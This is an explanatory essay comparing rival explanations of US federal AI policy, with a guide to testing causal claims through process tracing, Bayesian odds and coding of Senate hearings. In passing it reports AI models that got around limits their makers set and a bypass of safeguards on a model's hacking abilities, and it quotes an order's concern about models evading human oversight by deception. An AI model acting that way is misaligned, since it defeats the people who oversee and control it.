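# What drives US federal AI policy: extinction risk, consumer harm, competition and lobbying compared

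## The federal decisions and the rival explanations for them

US federal AI policy consists of the statutes, presidential orders, agency rules and enforcement actions that the government uses to promote, restrict or buy artificial intelligence. Congress has passed no general AI law. Presidents and the Commerce Department have made most of the large decisions since 2022, and some of those decisions ended soon after the president who made them left office.

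People who follow federal AI policy disagree about what drives it. Some attribute it to fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Others cite the harm AI products do to consumers, rivalry with China, worry about monopolies, or lobbying by companies for rules that suit them. All of these explanations concern the same fairly short list of decisions.

### What each instrument can do

Congressional hearings are not binding, though they occasionally lead to a bill. As evidence of what drives policy, they are useful mainly as a record of what legislators were thinking about at the time. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026) examines 15 hours of testimony from the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024.

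A statute can do far more but is far harder to pass. Both chambers have to pass the same text and the president has to sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. Only a statute can appropriate new money, create a new crime or give a regulator new powers. Congress can also use one to preempt (override) state law, an issue that keeps coming up in AI bills. Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in the 2025 budget bill. That failed, and by November they were trying similar language again (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced a draft with three years of preemption (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The free-market R Street Institute had warned in *AI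 Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) that preemption and liability, two of the issues lawmakers could not agree on when they tried to write a federal privacy law, would also complicate AI bills.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It relies on powers and money that Congress has already granted, it can bind private companies only where an existing statute allows it, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. For example, President Trump's June 2026 order on advanced models relies on existing appropriations and lets developers decline to have the government examine their models, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for legislators, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

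Federal agencies can enforce existing laws against harmful uses of AI without a new vote in Congress, but only where those laws already forbid the conduct. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices whether or not a company used AI to commit them. President Biden wrote in *Executive Order 14110* (2023) that using a new technology "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations". In *Executive Order 14409* (2026), President Trump told the attorney general to prioritize enforcing existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud against people who use AI to break into computers.

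Export rules are the government's quickest tool and in some ways its strongest. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need a license to leave the country. It can issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect without waiting for the usual public comment, as it did to restrict advanced chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). It can also change how strictly it judges license requests, again without asking Congress. Commerce can also act by letter. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, received a directive at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon in June 2026 barring every foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees, from its two newest models. Anthropic switched the models off for everybody that night. Just Security's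 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not make the order public.

### The main decisions, October 2022 to December 2026

- October 13, 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes controls on exporting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI.
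- January 20, 2025: Trump rescinds Biden's order; three days later he signs another, in the Federal Register (2025), telling advisers to review everything agencies did under it.
- May 2025: the Bureau announces that it will not enforce parts of a January 2025 rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, the "diffusion rule", as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains.
- May 19, 2025: Trump signs the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, AI deepfakes included.
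- December 11, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws, printed as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- January 15, 2026: the Bureau stops presuming that it will refuse licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and starts judging them case by case, on conditions that the law firm Baker McKenzie calls strict.
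- February and March 2026: Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in a dispute over military use, and the Pentagon labels the company a "supply chain risk".
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release.
- June 12, 2026: the Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.
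- November 19, 2026: a new Bureau rule requires licenses for chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centers are, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out.

Only one of these decisions is an act of Congress, and it deals with deepfakes. Four are about chips. The Bureau tightened its chip rules in 2022, loosened them in May 2025 and January 2026, and tightened them again in November 2026. Any single-motive explanation of US chip policy has to account for both the tightening and the loosening.

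### The candidate drivers

A driver is a cause that changed whether, when or in what form the government made a decision. The many worries that officials mention but that change nothing do not count. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, credited industry figures with delaying an order in May 2026. If that is right, their pressure was a driver because it affected the timing, even though Trump signed an order on AI security eleven days after the article appeared.

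Extinction-risk concern, which many writers call existential-risk concern, is the worry that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. People usually have in mind a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop. Catastrophic misuse is a separate concern, in which the AI does what its user asks and the user employs it to do large-scale harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Someone can worry about misuse without worrying about extinction.

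Section 3(k) of Biden's 2023 order defines a class of powerful models by the dangers they might pose, and lists misuse and loss of control as separate examples. Two of the examples are forms of misuse. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it might find and exploit software flaws on its own, for use in powerful cyberattacks. Another example is loss of control, where a model might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The definition does not mention extinction. In Trump's June 2026 order, the threshold for review depends only on a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", so it covers misuse but not loss of control. The Congressional Research Service described the change between the two orders as an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security.

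Consumer harm means injury to identifiable people from AI products, such as fraud, sexual deepfakes, discrimination in hiring or lending, and harm to children from chatbots. Unlike extinction risk, it already has victims who can complain, sue and testify.

People sometimes confuse competition policy and rivalry with China, partly because the two share a vocabulary. Competition policy, or antitrust, is government action against companies' market power. Rivalry with China is economic and military competition between states. Biden's order covers both. In section 2(b), "competitors" means firms that a dominant company might deprive of chips, computing power or data, while in section 2(h) it means other nations. The two aims can also conflict, since an official who wants American companies to beat Chinese ones may be reluctant to break up the biggest American companies.

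Chips also belong to both subjects. A dominant firm hoarding chips is an antitrust problem, but the 2022 export controls had nothing to do with that. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) cited China's military modernization, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses. The vocabulary of the newest rule is misleading too. The November 2026 controls are about customers renting chips through data centers in third countries, but their press release is titled *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Anyone who searched federal documents for "super intelligence" and counted the results as extinction risk policy would wrongly include it.

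Company lobbying differs from the other explanations because it is a means of influencing policy, not a reason for it. Firms ask for what they want, fund campaigns and hire people who know the right officials, and they can use any argument that works, including rivalry with China, which works well. David Sacks, the technology investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, argued in January 2026 that with 1,200 different state AI laws "we could lose the AI race", as Fortune (2026) quoted him. Taylor Budowich, who runs a $100 million campaign for candidates friendly to the industry, promised that "America will win the AI race against China, period", in Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. It is hard to tell from such statements whether rivalry with China is the motive, an argument chosen to persuade, or both. Philanthropic money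 raises the same difficulty, since a foundation that fears extinction may find that officials listen more readily to talk of bioweapons.

Bioweapons are the hardest case to sort. Suppose the government required companies to test their models, before release, for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. An official worried about terrorists or lone amateurs would classify the rule as a protection against catastrophic misuse, and the phrase about "non-experts" in Biden's definition fits that view. Someone who believes an engineered pandemic could end the human species would call the same rule a protection against extinction. So might someone who mainly wants the government to get used to inspecting frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A defense planner could classify it under rivalry with China, because weapons of mass destruction were among the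 stated reasons for the 2022 chip controls. All of these people could support the rule and later claim it as theirs. The rule's text would not show whose motive was behind it, because it would be the same whichever of them had got it passed.

The June 2026 directive to Anthropic quickly drew rival explanations. Anthropic said officials acted out of concern about misuse, because they had learned of a way around the safeguards that keep users from the model's hacking abilities. Some in the industry saw the directive as further punishment for a company that had quarreled with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic's own publicity, saying that "If you describe your product as a munition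 in every press release", the government will eventually believe it. Kahn reported that Ball also guessed that people worried about existential risk might welcome the directive because it could slow AI down, but their approval would not be evidence that they had caused it.

### Who holds which explanation

The best-known case that concern about extinction risk drives federal policy comes from reporters. In October 2023 Politico described a network of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, with salaries paid by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) quotes Politico's charge that the network was "pushing Washington to focus on the technology's long-term risks". Critics feared that this would distract Congress from rules that would constrain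 tech firms sooner. Lazzaro went further and treated the whole operation as Silicon Valley trying to sway the government from inside. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, took a similar view of the Horizon Institute, which also places fellows in government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes his complaint about the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". These accounts therefore describe the same fellows both as agents of people who fear extinction and as agents of the companies.

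Several Trump officials also attribute fear of AI to an organized campaign, in more heated terms. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might only want to crush their future competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* sets those remarks beside Sacks's phrase for the people he holds responsible, the "doomer industrial complex". Sacks has made separate charges against donors and against Anthropic. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He pointed to research in which Nirit Weiss-Blatt traces much of the money behind hundreds of pro-regulation groups to a few wealthy supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good.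 The month before, he had written that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve the industry it is supposed to govern. Sacks's charge against Anthropic therefore implies a commercial motive, whereas the donors may well believe in what they fund.

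Leach, the scholar who read through the Senate hearings, also thinks industry controls the message, but sees companies spreading hope and resignation rather than the fear Sacks describes. In Leach's account, they say that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American firms must build it before foreign rivals do. Senators then repeat these ideas, often without the qualifications. An Nvidia executive testified that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image at another hearing in the series. On this view, the companies do not need to win each vote because they have already shaped what legislators think is possible. Leach objects that this pushes aside harm to people now living, such as older Americans taken in by automated scams.

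Some policy analysts think competition with China is the main driver of federal AI policy. The R Street Institute, one of whose analysts had testified at three AI hearings, concluded in mid-2025 that "the AI race with China is now the dominant congressional concern". It based this on a comparison of two Senate hearings. In May 2023, senators and witnesses discussed licensing AI systems and creating a new federal regulator, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the senators to regulate. At the May 2025 hearing, titled "Winning the AI Race", Altman called requirements for advance government approval "disastrous". R Street welcomes the change and wants Congress to restrain the states, so it has a stake in the dispute.

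Some people who want stricter safety rules attribute their defeats to their opponents' money. The sums are large. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes $100 million super PACs, committees that may raise and spend without limit on elections, whose backers include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *The Influence Machine*, an essay on Substack, repeats a claim from LessWrong, a forum popular with safety advocates, that people in Washington now advise members of Congress against taking pro-safety positions. The claim is second-hand, and its sources are unnamed. Dissatisfaction with the results is easier to document. When the Obernolte–Trahan draft came out in June 2026, a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

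Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, disagrees with advocates who think the movement is losing. He told The New York Times in February 2026 that "the political winds have shifted in our direction". *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) quotes the remark while explaining why the Trump administration had begun to rethink its hands-off policy. Klare cites AI models that got around the limits their makers had set, the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, and a new model good enough at finding software flaws to alarm the people who defend government networks. Lobbying plays little part in this explanation. Steinhauser gave much the same reason, saying the winds had shifted "mostly because the capabilities are increasing".

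## How to state and test a claim about what caused a policy

"Fear of extinction drove AI policy" is hard to check because it specifies no decision and no alternative. Someone who believes it can cite the passage on loss of control in Biden's 2023 order, someone who doubts it can cite the chip rules, and neither has to concede anything. Political scientists who study single decisions use process tracing, which tests a causal claim about one case against the evidence that each rival explanation predicts. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, frames the question as "Was X a cause of Y in case Z?" Answering it requires choosing the outcome, saying what would have happened without the supposed cause, writing down what the rival explanations predict, and then weighing the evidence. These steps are best done in order, since almost any evidence can seem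 to fit an explanation chosen after reading it.

### Step 1: name the outcome

A cause can change how much attention officials pay to an issue, when they act, what they decide, or whether a proposal dies. It often affects some of these but not others. In May 2023, senators spent much of a hearing discussing licenses for AI systems, but Congress never enacted a licensing requirement, so whatever prompted the discussion affected attention and little else. Industry figures reportedly delayed Trump's order in May 2026, but a researcher would need to compare drafts from before and after they intervened to find out whether they also changed its content. Blocked proposals are the hardest to study, because a bill that never reaches a vote may leave few records of who stopped it.

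Researchers measure attention to an issue with content analysis, sorting passages of text into categories by written rules and counting the passages in each category. They can study a policy's content by comparing it with what each group asked for, a measure called preference attainment. Neither method shows why officials acted.

The usual theory of how issues get attention comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it, Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should address. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream includes elections, changes of personnel and the public mood. A policy window is a short period when someone can attach a proposal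 to a problem while politicians have a reason to act, and most windows close before anyone uses them. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) asks why governments never adopt some ideas that reach their agendas. Every general AI bill in Congress so far has reached the agenda but not become law.

On Kingdon's account, different people can be responsible for different parts of the same policy. Suppose researchers who fear extinction spend five years designing a scheme for testing AI models before release, and nobody in government takes it up. Then criminals use a model to shut down a chain of hospitals, and the White House wants something to announce within the month. The president signs an order adopting the scheme because it is ready. The attack explains the order's timing, and the researchers' work explains much of its content. Two commentators could disagree about whether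 extinction fear or cybercrime "drove" the order without noticing that one is explaining its content and the other its timing.

The attack on the hospitals is a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue up the government's agenda. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studied disaster politics, limited the term to events that are fairly rare, that cause harm or suggest worse harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. A decade of essays about superintelligence would not qualify. Testing whether a focusing event caused a policy requires checking what officials were already doing. If a draft order was circulating the week before, the event may only have sped it up.

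### Step 2: say what would have happened otherwise

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the supposed cause. For Biden's order, one version of the extinction claim would be that if nobody with influence over the drafting had worried about extinction, the order's definition of dangerous models would not have mentioned the evasion of human control. This claim is specific enough that it could turn out to be false, but it covers only one example in one definition. A claim about AI policy as a whole would require repeating the exercise for other decisions.

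The imagined change should be small, such as replacing two or three White House advisers. Removing the fear of extinction from American life altogether would also remove some of the leading AI companies, whose founders have cited that fear as a reason for starting them, and nobody can say what federal policy would look like then.

An explanation should also imply what someone would have had to change to get a different result. *A Seminal Achievement* (Bennett 2022) illustrates this with a car engine that will not run. The cause might be a fouled spark plug together with a partly clogged fuel line, or some other combination of faults, and each diagnosis implies a different repair. Similarly, if replacing two advisers would have removed a clause from an order, the advisers mattered. They don't explain the clause if it would have survived any change of advisers but been dropped after a phone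 call from a chip company.

Nobody can rerun 2023 to test what caused a policy. Researchers can measure the general effect of a message by randomly varying what they send to legislators, but they can't establish what produced a particular order this way. Evidence about a single decision comes from records such as drafts, dates and memos, and from what participants later told people.

### Step 3: write down what each rival explanation predicts

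Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, warn against comparing an explanation only with the claim that it is false. In their example, police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. "Somebody other than A did it" covers both possibilities, so nobody can say how likely the glove would be if that were true. Likewise, nobody can say how likely a piece of evidence would be if "something other than extinction fear caused the rule."

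A hypothetical rule requiring companies to test whether their models can help with biological weapons would have the same text whatever the motive behind it, but each motive would probably leave different evidence outside the text.

| Supposed driver | What one would expect to find | What would be surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction-risk concern | Early drafts that also covered loss of control | The same rule in a plan written before its authors had met anyone with that concern |
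| Concern about catastrophic misuse | Biodefense staff among the first authors, and tests aimed at what non-experts could do | No interest in other ways that non-experts could get the same help |
| Rivalry with China | Arguments over whether the tests would slow American firms, and help for the military | A willingness to delay American models while Chinese ones went ahead |
| Company lobbying | Large developers asking for the rule in private, perhaps because smaller rivals could not afford the tests | The same developers fighting the rule until the last day |

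Most policies have more than one cause, but a list like this can make the causes look like alternatives. Fairfield and Charman address this by treating each mixture of causes as a separate explanation. In their example, presidents who broke promises to protect domestic industry might have wanted to serve voters or to enrich themselves. The five possible explanations range from predominantly serving voters to predominantly enriching themselves, with three mixtures in between. Only one of the five can be right, even though three include both motives.

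### Step 4: weigh the evidence

Stephen Van Evera named four tests for evidence about a single case, and Andrew Bennett classified them by whether an explanation must pass the test to survive and whether passing confirms it. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) adapts Bennett's version and illustrates it with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about a missing racehorse and its dead trainer, John Straker.

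A *straw in the wind* is evidence that makes an explanation a little more or less plausible but neither proves it nor rules it out. In the story, the stable dog did not bark on the night the horse disappeared, which suggests that it knew the visitor. In AI policy, an example might be that a fellow paid by a foundation worried about extinction worked in the office that drafted a bill. This is weak evidence because such fellows may also work in offices that never produce anything about extinction.

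An explanation that fails a *hoop test* can be ruled out. In "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes could rule out Fitzroy Simpson, an outsider who had been hanging around the stables, because the stable boy was drugged with opium hidden in a curry that only Straker's household could have prepared. The same test can be applied to the claim that worry about loss of control set the threshold for government review in Trump's June 2026 order. The threshold covers only hacking abilities, so on a plain reading the claim fails. A defender might answer that advisers who feared loss of control settled for a hacking threshold because they could get nothing broader. Their fear could then still explain why there is a review at all, but this account would need its own evidence, and the wording of the threshold would be only weak evidence, a *straw in the wind*.

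Passing a hoop test can also support a claim. Mahoney points out that a hoop test is harder to pass when the evidence it requires is rarer. A president having heard of extinction risk before signing an order would be weak evidence that it motivated the order, since most people in politics had heard of it by late 2023. The evidence would be stronger if the drafters rewrote a clause the day after a briefing on extinction and changed nothing after a dozen briefings on other subjects.

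A *smoking gun* confirms an explanation, but an explanation can be right without one. An example would be an email in which the drafter of a clause on loss of control wrote that the clause was there because of extinction risk and that everyone else had wanted it removed. Officials seldom write such things down, so the absence of such an email proves little. Mahoney adds that a missing smoking gun counts for more when such evidence is usually found. If thirty former officials had given frank interviews about an order and none had mentioned extinction, that would count heavily against the claim that extinction risk was the reason for it.

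A *doubly decisive* test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. A single piece of evidence rarely does this, but several pieces combined sometimes can. In "Silver Blaze", Holmes rules out Simpson as Straker's killer, and rules out Straker himself because he could not have shattered his own skull. That leaves the horse, although the evidence against it is mostly straws in the wind. For an AI order, the combined evidence might be a series of drafts in which a clause first appears after a meeting about extinction, minutes of that meeting, and proof that every other faction opposed or ignored the clause. Elimination works only if the list of possible explanations is complete, which it never quite is for a federal policy.

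### Putting numbers on it

Fairfield and Charman would drop the four labels, because evidence supports an explanation to a greater or lesser degree and does not come in types. They use Bayes' rule instead, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. For two rival explanations, H₁ and H₂, and a piece of evidence E, it reads:

P(H₁ given E) / P(H₂ given E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E given H₁) / P(E given H₂)]

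The fraction on the left is the odds after seeing the evidence, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

The imaginary bioweapons rule can show how this works, using invented numbers. Explanation A is that concern about extinction produced the rule, and nobody would have proposed it otherwise. Explanation B is that worry about terrorists produced it, and it would have come out the same if nobody had feared extinction. We start by treating the two explanations as equally likely.

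The first clue is weak. A newspaper discovers that a fellow paid by a foundation worried about extinction worked in the drafting office. If the chance of finding this is 60% when A is true and 40% when B is true, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The odds then go from 1:1 to 1.5:1, and the probability of A rises from 50% to 60%.

Old files then turn up showing that the agency's biodefense staff wrote the same requirement two years earlier, before they had met anyone who feared extinction. We assign this discovery a 40% chance if B is true and a 2% chance if A is true, a ratio of 1 to 20 against A. Multiplying the earlier odds of 1.5 to 1 by 1/20 gives 0.075 to 1, so the probability of A falls to about 7%. Offsetting the files would take more than seven further clues as strong as the newspaper's, all independent of one another.

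That looks fairly conclusive, but the comparison left something out. Perhaps the biodefense staff's draft sat in a drawer until people who feared extinction got the agency to revive it, and neither group could have produced the rule alone. Call this explanation C. Fairfield and Charman say that anyone who thinks of a new explanation has to start again, so give each of the three an equal chance:

| Explanation | Before the evidence | Chance of the fellow | Chance of the old draft | After both clues |
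|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: extinction concern alone | 33% | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| B: misuse concern alone | 33% | 40% | 40% | 39% |
| C: both needed | 33% | 60% | 40% | 58% |

The rule depended on extinction concern under both A and C, which now have a combined probability of 61%. The figure was 7% when only two explanations were considered. The 61% owes little to the clues, however, because A and C together started at 67%. The evidence has nearly eliminated A but barely distinguishes B from C. Distinguishing them would require finding out what happened to the draft during its two years in the drawer.

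Fairfield and Charman applied the method to a 2005 reform in Chile that abolished a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield had argued that the right-wing opposition gave in because its presidential candidate had been complaining about inequality and the president publicly challenged the opposition to act on it. Government informants said that the governing coalition had considered abolishing the subsidy in several earlier reforms and had given up each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony about 1,000 times as likely if Fairfield's explanation was right as if Chile's consensus-minded institutions had produced the reform, since those institutions had not changed in the meantime. They judged it only about twice as likely under Fairfield's explanation as under another theory, that the right's wealthy supporters by then had less money in the subsidized assets,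 so it did little to rule that theory out.

They express these ratios in decibels, the unit for loudness, by taking ten times the logarithm of each. This lets them combine clues by adding decibels instead of multiplying ratios. A ratio of two is about 3 decibels, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30, roughly the level they would call decisive. The old files in the bioweapons example come to 13 decibels.

### Where such claims go wrong

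Sometimes several causes are present and each would have been enough on its own. For example, a White House might worry about both hackers and China, when either worry alone would have led to the same order. Removing one worry would not have prevented the order, so the counterfactual test makes it look as though neither mattered. Defining the outcome more narrowly often helps. Perhaps either worry would have produced an order, but only the worry about hackers would have produced one in June. If even the details would have been the same, the correct finding is that either cause was sufficient, and neither should get sole credit.

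Officials also give public reasons that differ from their private ones. An agency has to justify a rule on grounds that its statute recognizes, and a politician picks the argument most likely to persuade. The Commerce Department would cite national security for an export rule whether its officials were thinking about Chinese missiles, American market share or superintelligence. Because the citation is about equally likely in each case, it is weak evidence of which concern motivated the rule. Private records are usually better evidence, but a staffer may also choose a memo's arguments to persuade the boss.

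Observers make a related mistake when they assume that every member of a coalition shares the loudest member's reasons. It is more useful to ask whose departure would have made the proposal fail. A clause that only one member wanted is good evidence of that member's influence, unlike a clause that all of them wanted.

Some sources have an interest in claiming or assigning credit. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the evidence as "source S stated X" and asking how likely S would be to say it under each explanation. They criticize Derek Beach and Rasmus Pedersen, who wrote a textbook on process tracing, for trying to judge a statement's accuracy separately, before comparing explanations, since its accuracy depends on which explanation is right. An advocacy group that tells donors it won a clause would probably say so whether or not it had. Its enemies may say the same because they want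 somebody to blame. So when friends and critics of the AI safety movement agree that it is powerful, their agreement adds little evidence that it is. A group's admission that its campaign made no difference would be more informative.

Repetition makes this worse. If three newspaper stories rely on the same official, they amount to roughly one piece of evidence. A reader who thought each story favored an explanation by three to one, and assumed the stories were independent, would conclude that together they favored it by 27 to one rather than roughly three to one.

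Studying only cases where something happened can be misleading. Suppose safety-funded fellows had worked in the offices behind eight of ten successful AI provisions. If they had also worked in the offices behind 80 of 100 failed provisions, their presence would not predict whether a provision succeeded. A fair test has to include cases where people feared extinction and the government did nothing, and cases where it acted though nobody had mentioned extinction. In the Chilean case, the most informative evidence came from the years when the reform did not pass.

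### Whether anyone can set probabilities for a single event

Biden's October 2023 AI order was a single event, so nobody can count how often a given cause leads to such an order. Critics doubt that the probabilities in a Bayesian analysis of it mean much. *Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks 2020) examined scholars' claims for Bayesian process tracing, including the claim that it prevents confirmation bias, and concluded that the method currently introduces more bias than it corrects. Sirus Bouchat, writing in the same symposium as Bennett, objects to starting with equal odds because a researcher who knows the subject well is then claiming an ignorance they don't have.

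Fairfield and Charman concede much of this. A physicist has a theory of how the measuring instrument errs, and someone reading memos has no comparable theory. They accept that numbers can hide vagueness behind false precision, and that small changes can reverse the result when the evidence is mixed. In the first version of the bioweapons example, raising the chance of the old draft under A from 2% to 10% increases the final probability of A from 7% to 27%, and nobody could prove that 2% was the better guess. The work is also slow. Their full analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases.

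*Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield 2021) replies to Zaks and views the method much more favorably. Bennett later expanded on this defense in a review of Fairfield and Charman's book *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference*. Bennett argues that explanations are hard to divide into neat alternatives because the world is complicated, and that avoiding Bayes' rule does not make it simpler. Anyone who says that lobbying killed a bill has already judged how likely the evidence would be if lobbying had not killed it. Writing that judgment down lets other people challenge it. As far as Bennett knows, no one has proposed doing this formally for every piece of evidence. Researchers can also publish only their likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting odds.

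The defense supports the reasoning better than it supports the numbers. Much of the public evidence about AI policy consists of press reports and statements by interested parties, so a single percentage for "extinction fear caused it" would be mostly guesswork. Asking how likely each clue would be under each rival explanation is still useful, even without numbers. For example, David Sacks and a safety advocate could disagree completely about what a fellow's presence in a congressional office proves. They might find that their disagreement is about how often such fellows work in these offices without changing anything, which someone could check by counting.

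## Counting what congressional hearings discuss and who testifies

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, testified about AI before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The R Street Institute and Leach both use that hearing to support their explanations of federal policy. Someone who believes fear of extinction drives policy could quote Altman's warning that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Each side can find support in the transcript, so more quotes won't settle the argument. It would help to measure how much of the hearing was about each concern, which researchers do with content analysis.

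### Choosing the hearings and dividing the text

The choice of hearings can determine the result. R Street compared the May 2023 hearing, held by a Judiciary subcommittee under a Democratic majority, with a May 2025 hearing held by the Commerce Committee under Republicans. The later witnesses may have talked more about China because Congress had changed its mind, or because a different committee, with a different chair, had invited them to a hearing on "Winning the AI Race".

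Following one committee for several years, or drawing hearings at random from a full list, avoids part of this problem. *CoCoHD* (2024), a dataset of committee hearings, lets researchers compare committees and years, or follow a single speaker. *C-QUERI* (2025) splits hearings into questions and answers to study whether majority and minority members question witnesses differently. Hearings suit that comparison because members of both parties get turns to ask questions and witnesses have to respond.

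Official transcripts can be slow to appear. The Government Publishing Office did not print the transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee's May 2023 hearing, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), until the following year. Unofficial versions contain errors. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the same hearing, a remark by Marcus about OpenAI's original purpose begins "Emissions drift". He presumably said something about missions drifting, but an automated search for climate policy would count the remark.

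The researcher also has to choose a unit of text to count, such as a sentence, a paragraph or a whole statement. Longer units keep more context but mix subjects. Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, wondered in his opening statement whether AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or "more like the atom bomb", whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". A coder working sentence by sentence would record one hope and one danger separately, while one coding the whole statement would record them together, along with China, because Hawley later mentioned AI development there.

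### Writing the rules and checking them

Each category needs a written rule that a stranger could apply. The table gives possible rules for four of the supposed drivers of policy, with examples from the May 2023 hearing.

| Category | The speaker must | Passage to include | Passage to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction-risk concern | suggest that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity | Altman's earlier line, which Senator Richard Blumenthal read out, about a threat to "the continued existence of humanity" | Senator Dick Durbin calling the danger "profound" without saying what it is |
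| Consumer harm | describe injury to identifiable people from AI products | Blumenthal on impersonation fraud and voice cloning | Blumenthal on the loss of huge numbers of jobs |
| Rivalry with China | treat AI as a contest between states | Senator Chris Coons worrying that Chinese AI will reinforce the Communist Party's values | Marcus comparing AI systems to "bulls in a China shop" |
| Competition policy | discuss companies' market power | Marcus saying OpenAI is "largely beholden to Microsoft" | Blumenthal wanting product labels to "encourage competition based on safety" |

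Even the first example is not simple to code. After reading out Altman's line about humanity, Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and Altman answered him about jobs. Marcus said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. The coding rules have to specify whether to record the subject of the quotation, extinction, or the subject of Blumenthal's own question, jobs.

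Blumenthal called job losses "my biggest nightmare", and they don't fit any of the four categories. A researcher who took the categories from the usual arguments about AI policy, without reading any hearings first, would have to discard such passages or put them in a category that doesn't fit. There may be many of them. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) reports that lost jobs and insecure incomes account for 53.1% of the discussion of threats in parliamentary speeches about AI and work from 33 legislatures. That figure would not apply to AI debates in general, because the speeches were all about work. Jobs also appear among the opportunities in those speeches, in a group with productivity and labor shortages that makes up 34.9% of the hopeful passages. A coder therefore needs to record whether a speaker expects AI to create jobs or destroy them.

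Hawley's comparison to the atom bomb is harder to classify. One coder could label it extinction-risk concern, because a large enough nuclear war might end civilization. Another might label it catastrophic misuse, because bombs do harm when people use them. A third could argue that Hawley was only stressing the size of the invention, since he had just compared generative AI to the internet. He would count as raising extinction risk under a loose rule that accepted any comparison with nuclear weapons, but not under a strict one that required the speaker to say that humanity might die out or permanently lose control. The strict rule fits his later questions better, since he asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use language models to sway voters, and whether models trained on personal data would become better at holding people's attention.

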